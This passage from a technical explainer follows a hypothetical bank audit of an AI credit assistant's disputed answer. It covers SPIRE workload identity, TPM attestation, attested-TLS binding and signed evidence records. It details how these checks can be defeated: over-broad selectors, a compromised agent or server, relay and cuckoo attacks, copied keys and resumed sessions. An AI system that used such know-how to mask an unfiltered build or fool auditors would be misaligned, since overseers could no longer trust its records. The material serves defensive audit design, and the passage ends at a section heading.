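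A SPIFFE ID doesn't establish permission either. Vega lists authorisation as outside the scope of SPIFFE and SPIRE. Whether credit/assistant was allowed to read the applicant's tax return depends on the bank's access rules, which are recorded separately.

Vega lists among the design goals that SPIRE continuously verifies every workload "for integrity". Spina and colleagues disagree in a draft framework that the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, published in May 2026. They write that SPIRE's native checks evaluate platform metadata and scheduling state, and do not meet the framework's attestation requirements. The steps above support their view. With the bank's selectors, SPIRE would establish where Kubernetes had placed the assistant and which image it had started from, but would not detect a later change to the program in memory.

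### Selectors that match too much

A program matches an entry only if it has every property listed in the entry's selectors, so an entry with fewer selectors matches more programs. Suppose three programs run on the bank's GPU server in the namespace "credit". The first is the approved assistant. The second is a test build of the assistant that has no safety filter, and an engineer started it under the same service account. The third writes monthly reports and runs under its own account.

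| Selectors in the entry | Approved assistant | Test build without filter | Report tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace | Receives the name | Receives the name | Receives the name |
| Namespace and service account | Receives the name | Receives the name | No |
| Namespace, service account and image hash | Receives the name | No | No |

With the broadest entry, the report tool could obtain a valid certificate for credit/assistant without anyone forging anything or breaking into the server. The auditor could not detect this from the certificate, and might not detect it from the issuing records either, because they would show a correct match with the entry.

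Including the image hash makes the entry much more useful to an auditor, but the bank then has to update the entry with every release. The hash would have helped when the engineer returned the server to version 2 for a week. If each version of the model were part of its own image, version 2 would have matched no selector and received no certificate until somebody changed the entry. The bank would then have had a dated record of the change, even if the log still named version 3. But operators often store large model files outside the image, and an auditor then can't tell from the hash which version the assistant loaded.

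A proxy can undo the benefit of the image hash. Vega describes setups in which a proxy such as Envoy, a common open-source program for handling network traffic, obtains the SVID and opens the encrypted connections on the workload's behalf. The proxy then calls the agent, so if the selector covers the calling container's image, the bank has to register the proxy's hash. The engineer could replace the assistant behind the proxy and the hash would still match. An auditor should therefore ask which program held the private key.

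Narrow selectors also can't protect a key after SPIRE has issued it. The SPIFFE project assumes that workloads are isolated well enough that a malicious one can't steal another's credentials, and leaves it to the operator to decide how to isolate them. A bank administrator with full control of the GPU server could probably copy the assistant's private key from memory and use it elsewhere until the certificate expired.

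### A compromised agent or SPIRE server

The agent does the matching, and the SPIRE server doesn't repeat it. An attacker who took over the agent on the GPU server could therefore claim that any program had matched, and obtain a certificate for every name registered to that machine. Vega notes that the agent also requests SVIDs in advance and stores them until a workload asks, so the attacker might find the keys already there. The attacker should not be able to obtain certificates for names registered only to other machines, because the SPIRE server knows which agent is calling. The agent has no signing key of its own, so the bank can stop it from obtaining more certificates by blocking its access to the SPIRE server.

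An attacker who took over the SPIRE server could issue certificates binding any name in the trust domain to any key. The certificates would be cryptographically valid, and the recipient would not need a GPU server, an agent or an assistant. An administrator who can edit registration entries has much of this power without breaking into anything. This matters to the auditor because the bank normally controls its own trust domain.

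### Three ways to add hardware evidence

SPIRE doesn't require hardware evidence in node attestation. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* describes the join token, a single-use code that the SPIRE server generates and an administrator gives to the agent when it starts. Join tokens work on any Linux machine. An auditor who finds that the bank used them in March can conclude that somebody had a valid code, but can't infer anything about the machine.

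SPIRE's own TPM option, a plugin named tpm_devid, is stronger. It relies on a DevID, a key pair and certificate that identify one device. Either the manufacturer or the bank can create the DevID. According to Juneja's summary of the plugin's documentation in *Device & Workload Authentication using TPM, SPIRE & Envoy*, the SPIRE server sends the agent two challenges. One shows that the machine has the private key for the DevID certificate. The other shows that the key was created in a TPM and remains there, and that a trusted manufacturer certified the TPM.

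Neither challenge involves PCR values. The code documentation on pkg.go.dev, a public index of Go software, lists only two settings for the server side of the plugin. Both are sets of trusted certificates, so there is no setting for reference values. The published functions in a pkg.go.dev copy from 2024 check the DevID challenge, the link between the DevID and the TPM's attestation key, and credential activation. The plugin therefore very probably identifies the device the agent is on without checking what that device booted. These are older versions of the code, so the bank should confirm this for the release it runs. If it still holds, a GPU server with a tampered kernel would pass node attestation, because its TPM and DevID would be unchanged.

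A separate add-on, the *spire tpm plugin* on GitHub, also checks the device's identity. It admits a machine if a listed manufacturer certified its TPM or if the hash of the TPM's endorsement key is on a list.

#### Binding the agent to its host and location

*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the SPIRE server wait for an appraisal of the machine's state. It is an individual Internet Engineering Task Force draft from June 2026, not an adopted standard. It developed from a proposal for geofencing, which means allowing a workload to run only inside an approved area. *IETF 125 — RATS WG Presentation*, a slide deck for a meeting of the attestation working group, argues that SVIDs alone are not bound to physical hardware and that a virtual private network can easily disguise a machine's location.

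Under the draft, the host collects the public attestation key, hashes of the agent's program file and the location data, a hash that identifies the location sensor, a timestamp and a fresh nonce. It hashes all of these together and submits the result as the caller-supplied data of a TPM quote, which also covers the PCRs. If someone later replaces the location or the agent's hash, the combined hash no longer matches the quote. A verifier such as Keylime appraises all this evidence, and the SPIRE server issues or renews certificates only if the appraisal result satisfies its policy. The server can also place that result in the certificate as an extension marked critical, so that software that doesn't understand the extension rejects the certificate.

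Because the TPM doesn't interpret caller-supplied data, a tampered agent could submit the approved agent's hash instead of its own. To detect this, the draft's reference implementation uses Keylime to check the hash that the kernel's IMA recorded for the agent's file, a measurement the agent doesn't control. The location has no equivalent safeguard inside the TPM. The draft assumes that the operator has established the sensor's integrity by other means, such as a hardware inventory, and recommends comparing independent location sources, such as satellite positioning and a signed statement from a mobile network.

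Location may matter to a bank for legal reasons. The draft quotes a 2018 circular from the Reserve Bank of India that requires operators of payment systems to store all their payment data only in India. An operator can prove that its machine is within an approved area without revealing the coordinates by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that discloses nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Krishnan and colleagues warn that such a proof is only as reliable as the encoded boundary. If the boundary is wrong, a machine outside the approved area can produce a valid proof.

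The draft also has an optional mechanism that would suit an audit. The verifier derives each nonce from a secret and a running hash of all the earlier evidence:

**chain_n = H(chain_(n−1) || H(evidence_n))**

**nonce_n = HMAC(secret, n || chain_(n−1))**

H is again a hash function, and HMAC is a hash that only someone with the secret can compute. Suppose the bank deleted the evidence from 11:20 on 4 March. An auditor who got the secret from an outside verifier could recompute the chain from the remaining evidence, and the next nonce would not match. This would expose a gap in the machine's attestation history, though not a missing answer from the assistant.

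The main limitation for claim 3 is that the draft leaves the link between the agent and individual workloads to other specifications. The draft's evidence would expose a tampered agent, but an approved agent with a broad registration entry would still issue the assistant's identity to the report tool.

#### Issuing only while the verdict is PASS

Each appraisal in the MITRE framework ends in a verdict of PASS, ALERT or FAIL, and Spina and colleagues suggest using that verdict to control a machine's SPIRE credentials. A machine with a PASS may receive and renew SVIDs, while one with a FAIL should get no new ones, and the operator should revoke its existing ones or let them expire. The operator decides how to handle an ALERT, and might keep the credentials valid while monitoring the machine more closely. This is implementation guidance, so a system can conform to the framework without following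 it.

The meaning of a PASS depends on how much evidence the operator collects. The framework's Hardware profile covers only the protected environment and its firmware. The Workload profile adds the software images, and the Full profile adds the behaviour of the running system. If the bank used the Hardware profile, its server could receive a PASS while running the test build without the filter. The framework is designed for machines with a TEE, but a bank with only a TPM could copy the idea by having Keylime supply the verdict.

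| | SPIRE's tpm_devid plugin | Krishnan and colleagues | Spina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware evidence | Device key held in a certified TPM | TPM quote over PCRs, agent hash and location | TEE report, plus image and runtime evidence in the deeper profiles |
| Does it appraise the machine's software? | Very probably not | Yes, including the agent | Yes |
| Does it cover the assistant's own program? | No | No | Only in the Workload and Full profiles |
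| When must the check succeed? | When the agent joins | At each issue or renewal | At each issue or renewal |

### How long a credential can outlast a change

Even with a connection between verdict and issue, an SVID remains valid for a while after the machine's state has changed. Spina and colleagues recommend that its lifetime not exceed two to three attestation intervals. Suppose the bank checks its GPU server every 60 seconds and issues SVIDs that last three intervals, or 180 seconds. The worst case on 4 March would look like this:

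| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:18:00 | The server passes its check |
| 11:18:01 | An unapproved program starts on the server |
| 11:18:59 | SPIRE renews the assistant's SVID for 180 seconds, because the latest verdict is still PASS |
| 11:19:00 | The server fails its check, and SPIRE stops renewing |
| 11:20:00 | The disputed session begins |
| 11:21:59 | The last SVID expires |

The credential outlasts the change by 238 seconds. A credential can outlast a change by at most one interval plus the lifetime of the SVID, plus any delay in appraising the evidence and delivering the verdict. Without that delay, the limit here is 60 + 180 = 240 seconds. With SPIRE's default SVID lifetime of one hour, it would be 61 minutes.

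The limit rises if the server stops reporting. The framework recommends declaring a FAIL after two intervals without a report. If SPIRE continued to rely on the last PASS until then, it could renew an SVID almost 120 seconds after the last report, and the credential could remain valid for about 300 seconds. The bank could avoid the extra minute by requiring a new verdict before each renewal.

Revocation could shorten the exposure, but the trust bundle is poorly suited to it. Removing a signing key from the bundle would invalidate every SVID that depends on that key, including those of healthy machines. The change would also take time to spread. If a bundle doesn't specify a refresh interval, the SPIFFE specification suggests a relatively short one, such as five minutes, but a 180-second SVID would expire before then.

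An auditor who has only the certificate can't distinguish this case from normal operation, because the certificate was valid at 11:20 and the SPIRE server had followed its policy when issuing it. The auditor would see the problem in the 11:19 verdict, so the bank has to archive all verdicts, including failures, along with the certificates.

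## How is one AI session tied to an attested machine?

The auditor may now have a good attestation quote from the bank's GPU server and a valid certificate for credit/assistant, both covering 11:20 on 4 March. These describe the server, but they don't establish claim 4, that the loan officer's connection reached it.

Suppose the bank also has a test server that runs the assistant without the safety filter. The officer's application connects to the test server and asks for evidence before it sends the question. The test server forwards the nonce to the GPU server, receives a quote and passes it back. The quote is genuine and fresh, lists only approved software and would pass all eight checks. The application then sends the officer's question to the test server.

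*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes the general form of a relay attack, in which a compromised endpoint claims the properties of another system under the attacker's control. TLS doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary TLS certificate identifies a server but doesn't describe the software running on it.

### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described a version of the attack for TPMs in 2008, in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform*. A user wants to know whether a computer is infected. Malware on the computer forwards the user's attestation request to another machine, which has a genuine TPM and is controlled by the attacker. That TPM returns a valid answer, but the answer describes the attacker's machine. Parno named this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests.

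An auditor who visits the bank's data centre in June could run into the same problem. If the auditor repeats credential activation over a cable to the GPU server, software on that server could pass the challenge to a TPM in the next rack. That TPM's EK certificate and its machine's platform certificate would both be valid, so the auditor has to know in advance which TPM belongs in the machine under inspection. As one remedy, Parno considered printing a hash of the TPM's public key on the computer's case. If the bank's server has such a label, someone other than the bank should have attached or recorded it.

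A loan officer who reaches the server remotely needs evidence that identifies the connection itself, since a label is no use over a network.

### From the hardware key to the request

A TLS 1.3 connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange fresh public values, called key shares, and each computes the same secret from them. The server also sends its certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key. Both sides then use the shared secret to derive the keys that encrypt the session.

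The officer's question depends on five links:

1. **Hardware key.** The EK certificate and credential activation connect the attestation key to a genuine TPM.
2. **Measured state.** The attestation key signs the PCR values.
3. **Connection key.** The same quote contains a hash of the server's TLS public key.
4. **Session.** The server signs the handshake with the matching private key.
5. **Request.** The question travels inside that session, and the assistant records it.

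The third link is the transport binding. The quote's field for caller-supplied data is large enough for a hash, so the server can fill it with:

**data = H(nonce || TLS public key)**

The officer's application checks the quote as before. It then computes the same hash from the nonce it sent and the public key in the certificate it received, and compares the result with the signed data. If the test server relays the GPU server's quote, the hash in that quote was computed from the GPU server's key. The comparison therefore fails if the test server presents its own certificate, and if it presents the GPU server's certificate, it can't sign the handshake. The idea is older than current TEEs. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* credits Paverd with a TPM protocol that puts a fingerprint of a temporary TLS key into the attestation.

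The nonce is still necessary. Suppose the GPU server made its TLS key at 9:00 and produced a quote containing the key's hash, and an engineer started an unapproved program at 10:00. Without a nonce, the server could present the 9:00 quote at 11:20, and the key would still match even though the quote predates the program.

| Caller-supplied data | Can the server reuse an old quote? | Can another machine relay a new quote? |
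|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Nonce | No | Yes |
| Hash of the TLS key | Yes, while the key is in use | Only with the private key |
| Nonce and TLS key | No | Only with the private key |

The bank can use the key in the assistant's SVID as the TLS key. The auditor would then find the same public key in the certificate that names the workload and the quote that describes the machine. SPIRE creates a new key at each renewal, so the bank needs at least one quote per certificate. With only one quote per one-hour certificate, the officer might rely on evidence almost an hour old. A quote for every session, with its own nonce, would be fresher but would slow down each new connection.

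This hash alone is not enough to establish two of the links. Any program on the GPU server with access to the TPM could submit a hash of its own TLS key, so the auditor has to use the IMA list and the server's access rules to rule that out. The link to the request is also weak evidence for an outsider, because the officer's application and the assistant share the session's encryption keys and either could fabricate a recording of the traffic. The server's signature covers only the handshake, so the question and answer need their own signed hashes.

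### What MITRE requires

Spina and colleagues set out seven provisions for transport binding, numbered TB-1 to TB-7. A bank with only a TPM can apply most of them.

| | Provision | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| TB-1 | The evidence commits to the TLS public key | The quote contains the hash of the SVID's key |
| TB-2 | The evidence is fresh | It contains a nonce, or a trusted timestamp or hardware counter |
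| TB-3 | The client compares the key and rejects a mismatch | The officer's application refuses to send the question |
| TB-4 | The client should keep to the same certificate for the whole session | A server can't substitute another certificate halfway through |
| TB-5 | The operator discloses how it protects the private key | The bank states whether administrators can read it from memory |
| TB-6 | The operator discloses whether it attests during or after the handshake | The auditor can look up known attacks on that method |
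| TB-7 | The client should be able to query the current status | The application can ask again during a long session |

TB-3 is easy to get wrong. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists a security advisory for Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform whose client could accept AMD evidence with the caller-supplied field empty or missing. The hardware had signed the evidence correctly, but nothing tied it to a connection.

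Spina and colleagues argue that committing to the public key is enough, even though the session uses different keys, because only the holder of the private key can complete the handshake. The argument is sound as long as the attested program is the only holder, but a signed report can't establish that. As Sardar and colleagues point out, the AMD firmware signs whatever value the virtual machine supplies and has no information about how the program generated the key or who else has a copy. They cite a 2025 flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return poor random numbers while reporting success. A program that relied on those numbers alone could have created a guessable key and still obtained a valid report for it.

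The bank faces a simpler version of this problem, in which an administrator could copy the assistant's key from the server's memory. The bank could keep the key in the TPM instead, but the TPM would then have to sign every handshake, and its speed would limit the rate of new connections.

### Evidence during the handshake or after it

TB-6 exists because researchers found relay attacks on designs that deliver evidence inside the handshake. Spina and colleagues attribute the formal proof to a special interest group of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. They very probably mean the work of Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and his co-authors, who presented their results to that group and published the analysis in its repository.

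The researchers modelled the protocols in ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, states the property they tested. For any piece of evidence e:

**client accepts e with key x, and server produces e with key y ⇒ x = y**

If the property holds, the client's session and the server's session are the same one. Sardar distinguishes three levels, according to which key x and y stand for:

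| Level | Key | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The secret computed from the two key shares | Nothing directly; later keys derive from it |
| 2 | The client's handshake key | The client's last handshake message |
| 3 | The client's application key | The officer's question |

A higher level implies the lower ones, and the officer needs level 3. Sardar and colleagues tested seven ways of filling the caller-supplied field from nonces, the server's public key and an early value derived from the handshake, and found relay attacks on all seven. Sardar explains that these designs bind the evidence to a server that has not yet authenticated itself, so evidence inside the handshake can reach level 2 at most.

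If the field contains only a nonce, an attacker only has to relay it, as the test server did. An attack is harder if the field contains the server's public key, because the attacker also needs the private key, either through a leak or because the operator gave copies to several machines. This is realistic at the bank, where an administrator might be able to copy the key.

#### What the findings changed

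In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI reports that the researchers found its own product vulnerable, along with Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a proof of concept from the consortium. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026 and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The consortium archived its code in July, one proposed standard was withdrawn the next day, and in September the vendor Privasys moved to providing evidence after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say that Contrast and Meta's system remain vulnerable.

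*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* is an individual draft in which the researchers argue their own case, although a peer-reviewed conference accepted the underlying paper. Its count of published advisories mixes different faults. Judging by its title, the most severe advisory concerns policies that fail to detect substituted software images, which is not obviously a handshake problem. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a vendor's blog post, accepts the findings but places the flaw in a particular protocol construction, not in the hardware or remote attestation itself. That seems right, so an auditor should ask which construction the bank used.

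The alternative is to finish an ordinary handshake first. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the client then send a request with a fresh value, and the server return a certificate message that contains its evidence. Both sides authenticate this exchange with a value derived from the finished session. Suppose an attacker has copied the GPU server's private key and opened a session with the officer. If the attacker asks the GPU server for evidence over a second connection, the reply contains that connection's value, so the officer's application rejects it. This method adds an extra exchange before the first question.

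Spina and colleagues describe this approach as proven secure against relay. In April 2026, Sardar wrote more cautiously that it had no known attacks. There is no finished standard. The charter on the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page calls for fresh evidence on each connection without changes to TLS. As of September 2026, the working group had adopted only a use-case document, and the competing protocols remained individual proposals.

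*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents another approach, called TLSLatch. During the handshake, the server attests its fresh key share rather than its long-lived certificate key. A client-side gate holds back the client's remaining messages, including any data, until the evidence passes. A stolen certificate key alone should not be enough to defeat this, because the attacker would also need the secret behind the key share. TLSLatch isn't among the seven mechanisms that Sardar and colleagues tested.

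#### The right software on the wrong server

A diversion attack sends the client to a different server that runs the same approved software. The evidence accurately describes that server, so the key comparison succeeds. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found that Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF proposal are vulnerable to this attack because they send evidence in place of the server's usual certificate and never verify the server's identity. Someone who had broken into any one machine running the approved software could use it against every client that accepts that software.

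If the bank's software supplier ran an identical copy of the assistant for demonstrations, the officer's application could not tell the two copies apart by their measurements. The application therefore has to check the SVID as well as the evidence. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a further safeguard, an endorsement of the organisation the machine belongs to, so that the client can reject hardware that an attacker could physically tamper with.

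### The gateway in front of the assistant

So far the officer's application has connected directly to the GPU server. In practice the bank would probably put a web gateway in front, which checks the officer's login, inspects the request for attacks and chooses between two GPU servers. To read the request, the gateway has to end the officer's TLS connection and open another to the server. The officer's application then sees the gateway's public key, which can't match the key in the GPU server's evidence. Spina and colleagues say this constraint affects most real deployments.

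They list three remedies:

| Remedy | What the officer can verify | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the encrypted connection without opening it | The GPU server, directly | The gateway can't route by web address or inspect requests |
| Add an inner encrypted channel between the application and the GPU server | The GPU server, through the inner channel | Both ends need extra software, and no standard exists yet |
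| Attest the gateway, and bind it to the GPU server | The gateway only | The officer must trust the gateway to forward requests correctly |

Forwarding is the simplest remedy for the bank. A few hundred officers don't need elaborate routing, and the assistant could check their logins itself. The gateway could no longer inspect requests, so the bank would have to run any inspection on the GPU server, where IMA could measure it.

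If the bank's security policy requires the gateway, the inner channel preserves claim 4. The application and the assistant agree on a separate key, and the quote contains that key's hash instead of the TLS key's. The gateway can still see who is connecting and when, but not the question. *Bridging Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocol Proxies* (Ritz, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this that relies on the gateway's cooperation. The officers should use an installed application, because a web page would get its checking code from the gateway, which could change it.

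Attesting the gateway requires the fewest changes, but the officer's connection would look the same whether the gateway sent the request to the GPU server or the test server. To establish which server received it, the auditor would need evidence of the gateway's software, its routing configuration for 4 March, and a record that connects the officer's request to one onward connection.

Server pools are a problem even with plain forwarding, because operators often install one TLS key on every machine in a pool. Evidence from either GPU server would then match a connection to the other, which is the shared-key condition for relay. SPIRE gives each copy of the assistant its own key, so the bank avoids this if it uses SVIDs for the officers' connections. Some officers may also reach the assistant by another route, such as a gateway for branch offices. Spina and colleagues want operators to document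 the binding on each route separately.

### Resumed sessions and early data

TLS also lets a returning client skip part of the handshake. After a full handshake, the server gives the client a ticket that it can present later to resume the session. The resumed session gets new encryption keys, but the server doesn't send its certificate again, and the attestation isn't repeated.

Suppose the officer connects at 9:00, verifies the evidence and receives a ticket. Someone installs an unapproved program at 10:00, and the officer uses the ticket to resume the session at 11:20. The session is properly encrypted, but its evidence is 140 minutes old. The saved 11:20 handshake contains no server signature, so in June the auditor would also need the 9:00 handshake and proof that the ticket connects the two.

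Spina and colleagues offer three ways to limit this. The bank can disable tickets, so every connection needs a full handshake and new evidence. It can limit a ticket's lifetime to the attestation interval, which would be 60 seconds if the bank checks its server every minute. Or the application can query the server's current status before it sends anything on a resumed session, which adds another exchange. For a bank with a few hundred officers, disabling tickets is probably easiest to explain to an auditor.

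Early data creates a worse problem. It saves a round trip by letting a resuming client send its first request with its first handshake message, before the server has replied. An attacker who captures that message can send it again, even to a different server if the servers in the pool share the keys that protect their tickets. A question meant for one GPU server could then be answered by the other, whose evidence the officer never saw. Spina and colleagues require operators to disable early data on attested endpoints, or to reject it and demand a full handshake when a client asks for evidence. Either measure would delay the bank by only a fraction of a second.

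### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a large service with an inner channel of this kind. It handles requests from Apple devices when they need a larger model than the device can run. Apple described the design in June 2024 in *Private Cloud Compute: A new frontier for AI privacy in the cloud*.

Each server, or node, contains a Secure Enclave, Apple's security processor, and runs only code that Apple has signed and the node has measured. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in a transparency log, a public record in which later changes can be detected. Before sending a request, a device obtains certificates and attestations for a small set of nodes and checks that each node is certified hardware and that its software appears in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it.

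The load balancers, which sit outside the protected boundary, choose which nodes to offer but have no key to the request, so Apple can use a pool of nodes without breaking the binding. The node certificates also guard against diversion to a stranger's machine, which could run the same software but would have no certificate from Apple. An outside company relays the requests to hide the user's network address, which makes it harder to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised node. An attacker who took over one node could decrypt only the requests that devices had encrypted to that node.

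The design protects users when they send a request but is less helpful to someone who investigates afterwards. Apple says that nodes delete the user's data after answering and have no general-purpose logging, so an auditor couldn't recover a disputed answer from a node three months later. The bank could copy Apple's method of encrypting requests to attested nodes, but it would have to add the record-keeping that Apple deliberately left out.

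Meta's Private Processing is a comparable service that provides AI features for WhatsApp. According to Sardar, Meta's design put only the client's TLS nonce in the evidence, and the security firm Trail of Bits missed the relay problem in an extensive review. Meta's updated specification adds the server's public key, but Sardar and colleagues still count that combination among the seven vulnerable ones. A security review can therefore miss this kind of attack if it does not examine the binding formally.

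### Tokens for an agent's actions

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. The bank's assistant might request an applicant's file from an outside credit bureau, and the bureau would want to know which program sent the request. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes tying each permission to make such a request to an enclave, a program's protected area in a TEE.

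In Sharma's design, the agent gets an SVID and exchanges it for a token that permits one class of action during one short period, which lasts 60 seconds in the paper's medical example. The token is bound to the enclave's measurement so that a compromised program elsewhere on the host can't reuse it. At the bank, a token might permit "read credit file" until 11:21 for the enclave with the approved measurement.

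Checking the measurement alone would not stop a thief from using a copied token, because the copy contains the same measurement. The bureau would also have to check that the sender holds a private key that exists only in the enclave, and that the enclave's evidence commits to this key. The officer's application makes the same comparison with the TLS key. Sharma covers this binding in one bullet point and does not explain how to check it.

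The paper reports no test of the token. Sharma checked a model of the wider system by computer and found no violations in 324 distinct states. The model's five variables cover policies, actions, the network, enforcement decisions and the state of the output filter, but none represents a token or a measurement. Sharma mentions a proof-of-concept implementation but reports no trial on TEE hardware, and leaves performance measurements to future work. The language model runs on an untrusted GPU outside the enclave, so a valid token would identify the program that enforced the policy but not the language model that chose the action.

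## What is in a signed evidence bundle, and how is it checked?

Even if the officer's question reached the attested server, the auditor must still establish that the answer in the file came from that session (claim 5) and that the bank has handed over every session (claim 6). The machine's quote and the assistant's certificate contain neither the question nor the answer, so the bank has to record each session and tie the record to hardware evidence. The evidence bundle is the set of records, quotes, attestation results and certificates that the bank gives the auditor. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) argues that even a system attested by a TEE cannot be audited unless it keeps tamper-evident records.

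### A TRACE record, field by field

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for records of this kind. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, introduced it in June 2026. According to OPAQUE (2026), its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the project, and the founding collaborators are AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. AMD and Intel make processors that TRACE relies on, so they have a commercial interest in its success.

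On 25 August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE and that the foundation would provide vendor-neutral governance. Both organisations said the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that they later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks, but automated build systems download packages too, so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies use it.

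The project's package page, *TRACE* (2026), calls the specification draft version 0.1 and warns of breaking changes before version 1.0. The August announcements mention no newer version. The page lists support for Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's H100 GPU, along with an OPAQUE option that users must request. It doesn't list TPMs, and the only addition planned for version 0.2 is a generic category for GPUs. Unless a later release has changed this, the bank can't put its TPM quotes into a standard TRACE record, but it could copy the record's layout.

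The page prints a sample record for a payments agent. Its main fields come from very different places:

| Field | Content | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| subject | The workload's SPIFFE ID | An identity authority issued the name, and software copied it into the record |
| model | Provider, name, version and a hash of the weights | Software asserts it, unless the machine measured the model file |
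| runtime | The type of TEE, its measurement and an address for reference values | The processor measured it |
| policy | A hash of the rules for the agent, and whether the software enforces them | Software asserts it |
| data_class | A label such as "confidential" | Software asserts it |
| tool_transcript | A hash of the agent's tool calls, and their number | Software asserts it |
| build_provenance | The build service, a hash and a security level for the build process | The build service asserted it before deployment |
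| appraisal | A status such as "affirming", the verifier and its policy | A verifier judged it |
| transparency | The address of an entry in a public log | The log's operator can confirm it |
| cnf | A public key | Software supplies it, and hardware evidence covers it only if the signed report includes its hash |

The processor measured only one of the ten values in the record. An auditor can check that a policy file matches its hash, but no calculation on the record can establish that the software enforced the policy. The project page's claim that each field is independently verifiable is therefore too strong.

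A claim made by software can still be good evidence if the hardware measured the program that made it and someone outside the bank reviewed that program. The auditor then has reason to believe the policy field, because the approved program writes "enforce" only when enforcement is on. If the hardware measured only the firmware, the policy field is no better evidence than the "filter on" entry in the bank's old log.

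The subject field looks official and is easy to overrate. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also notes, an agent with a correctly issued SVID can be running a compromised model. The number of tool calls is also easy to overrate. TRACE's reference software records calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools. If an agent reached the credit bureau by another route, the record could list three calls when there had been four.

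The sample lacks three things the auditor needs. It has no field for the agent's final answer, so it can't settle claim 5. It contains the measurement as plain text without the processor's signed report, and the verifier's status without the verifier's signature. A bank using this layout would have to archive the signed originals and add a hash of the answer.

The sample's issue time, written as a count of seconds, is 23 June 2025, a year before the date in its log address. The values are only illustrative, but an auditor should compare these two dates in real records, because software on the bank's server writes the issue time and an outside log can confirm when the entry arrived.

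### Tying the answer to the machine

Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, proposes a record that does include the answer. An action evidence package is a signed record of what an automated system did, on whose authority and with what outcome. The proposal is an individual draft, and it describes a core set of claims with these parts:

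- an identifier for the action
- a hash of the authority for it, which at the bank could be the rule that lets this officer open this application
- a hash of the requested action, here the officer's question
- a hash of the outcome, here the assistant's answer
- optionally, a hash of the previous record
- a hash of the attestation evidence for the machine

Each hash has to cover an exact sequence of bytes. Suppose the assistant's answer ended with a blank line and the bank's database removed that line before storing the answer. The officer would see the same text, but the hash of the stored answer would no longer match the one in the bundle, and in June the bank would look as if it had edited the file. The bank should therefore archive the original bytes as well as the displayed text.

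A reference from the record to the quote isn't enough. The bank could take a genuine quote from 4 March, write a new record in May and put the quote's hash in it. The link also has to run the other way, from the quote to the record. Output binding provides this by including a hash of the recorded output in the signed evidence. The simplest version uses the quote's caller-supplied data:

**data = H(nonce || H(record))**

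If the bank later changes a word of the answer, the hash of the record will no longer match the signed data. For claim 5, the record should also include a hash of the handshake that opened the officer's connection. The auditor can compare that hash with the handshake the officer's application saved, which connects the answer to the session.

### Sokolov's experiment

Sokolov's demonstration, which ran on a single workstation with a TPM emulator called swtpm, also tested output binding. A simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3, with a made-up digest representing the model in register 3. Sokolov then wrote a synthetic action record, combined the hash of its outcome with a fresh nonce, and requested a quote with the combined value as caller-supplied data. A minimal verifier program checked the signature, the caller-supplied data and the registers.

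The paper defines verdicts in pairs, one on permission and one on the machine. The verifier works out the permission verdict from the record and the operator's rules, and the result is Authorised, Unauthorised or Indeterminate. The machine verdict is Attested if the evidence matches the reference values, Contested if it contradicts them, and Expired if the evidence is stale or something it depends on, such as a key or an endorsement, has lapsed.

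| Case | What Sokolov did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Requested a quote in the good state with a fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | Extended register 3 with a different digest, to represent a swapped model | Contested |
| C | Presented the quote from case A in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding | Presented a forged outcome with the quote from case A | Rejected before any verdict |

The synthetic record was always authorised, so the run covered three of the nine possible pairs. Sokolov considers "Authorised, Contested" the most interesting pair, because the operator's log shows no problem while the hardware evidence contradicts it. In the bank's case, the question would be permitted and the answer properly signed, but the server would have loaded something other than version 3.

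Sokolov lists four caveats besides the emulated TPM. The verifier did not check the certificates that connect a key to a manufacturer. The record was synthetic. The match between the verdicts and the draft standard for attestation results is provisional. The run tried only one route to each verdict and never hashed a real model file. One could add that all four outcomes follow from how hashes and signatures work, so the experiment mainly shows that the parts fit together.

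Sokolov defines "Expired" for someone deciding whether to trust a machine now, so the definition would need adjusting for an audit. By June, the assistant's certificate has lapsed and the March nonce is old, and every record in the bundle would count as Expired if the definition were read literally. Because the auditor is asking about 4 March, they should apply the test as of that date.

#### A second run with a real verifier

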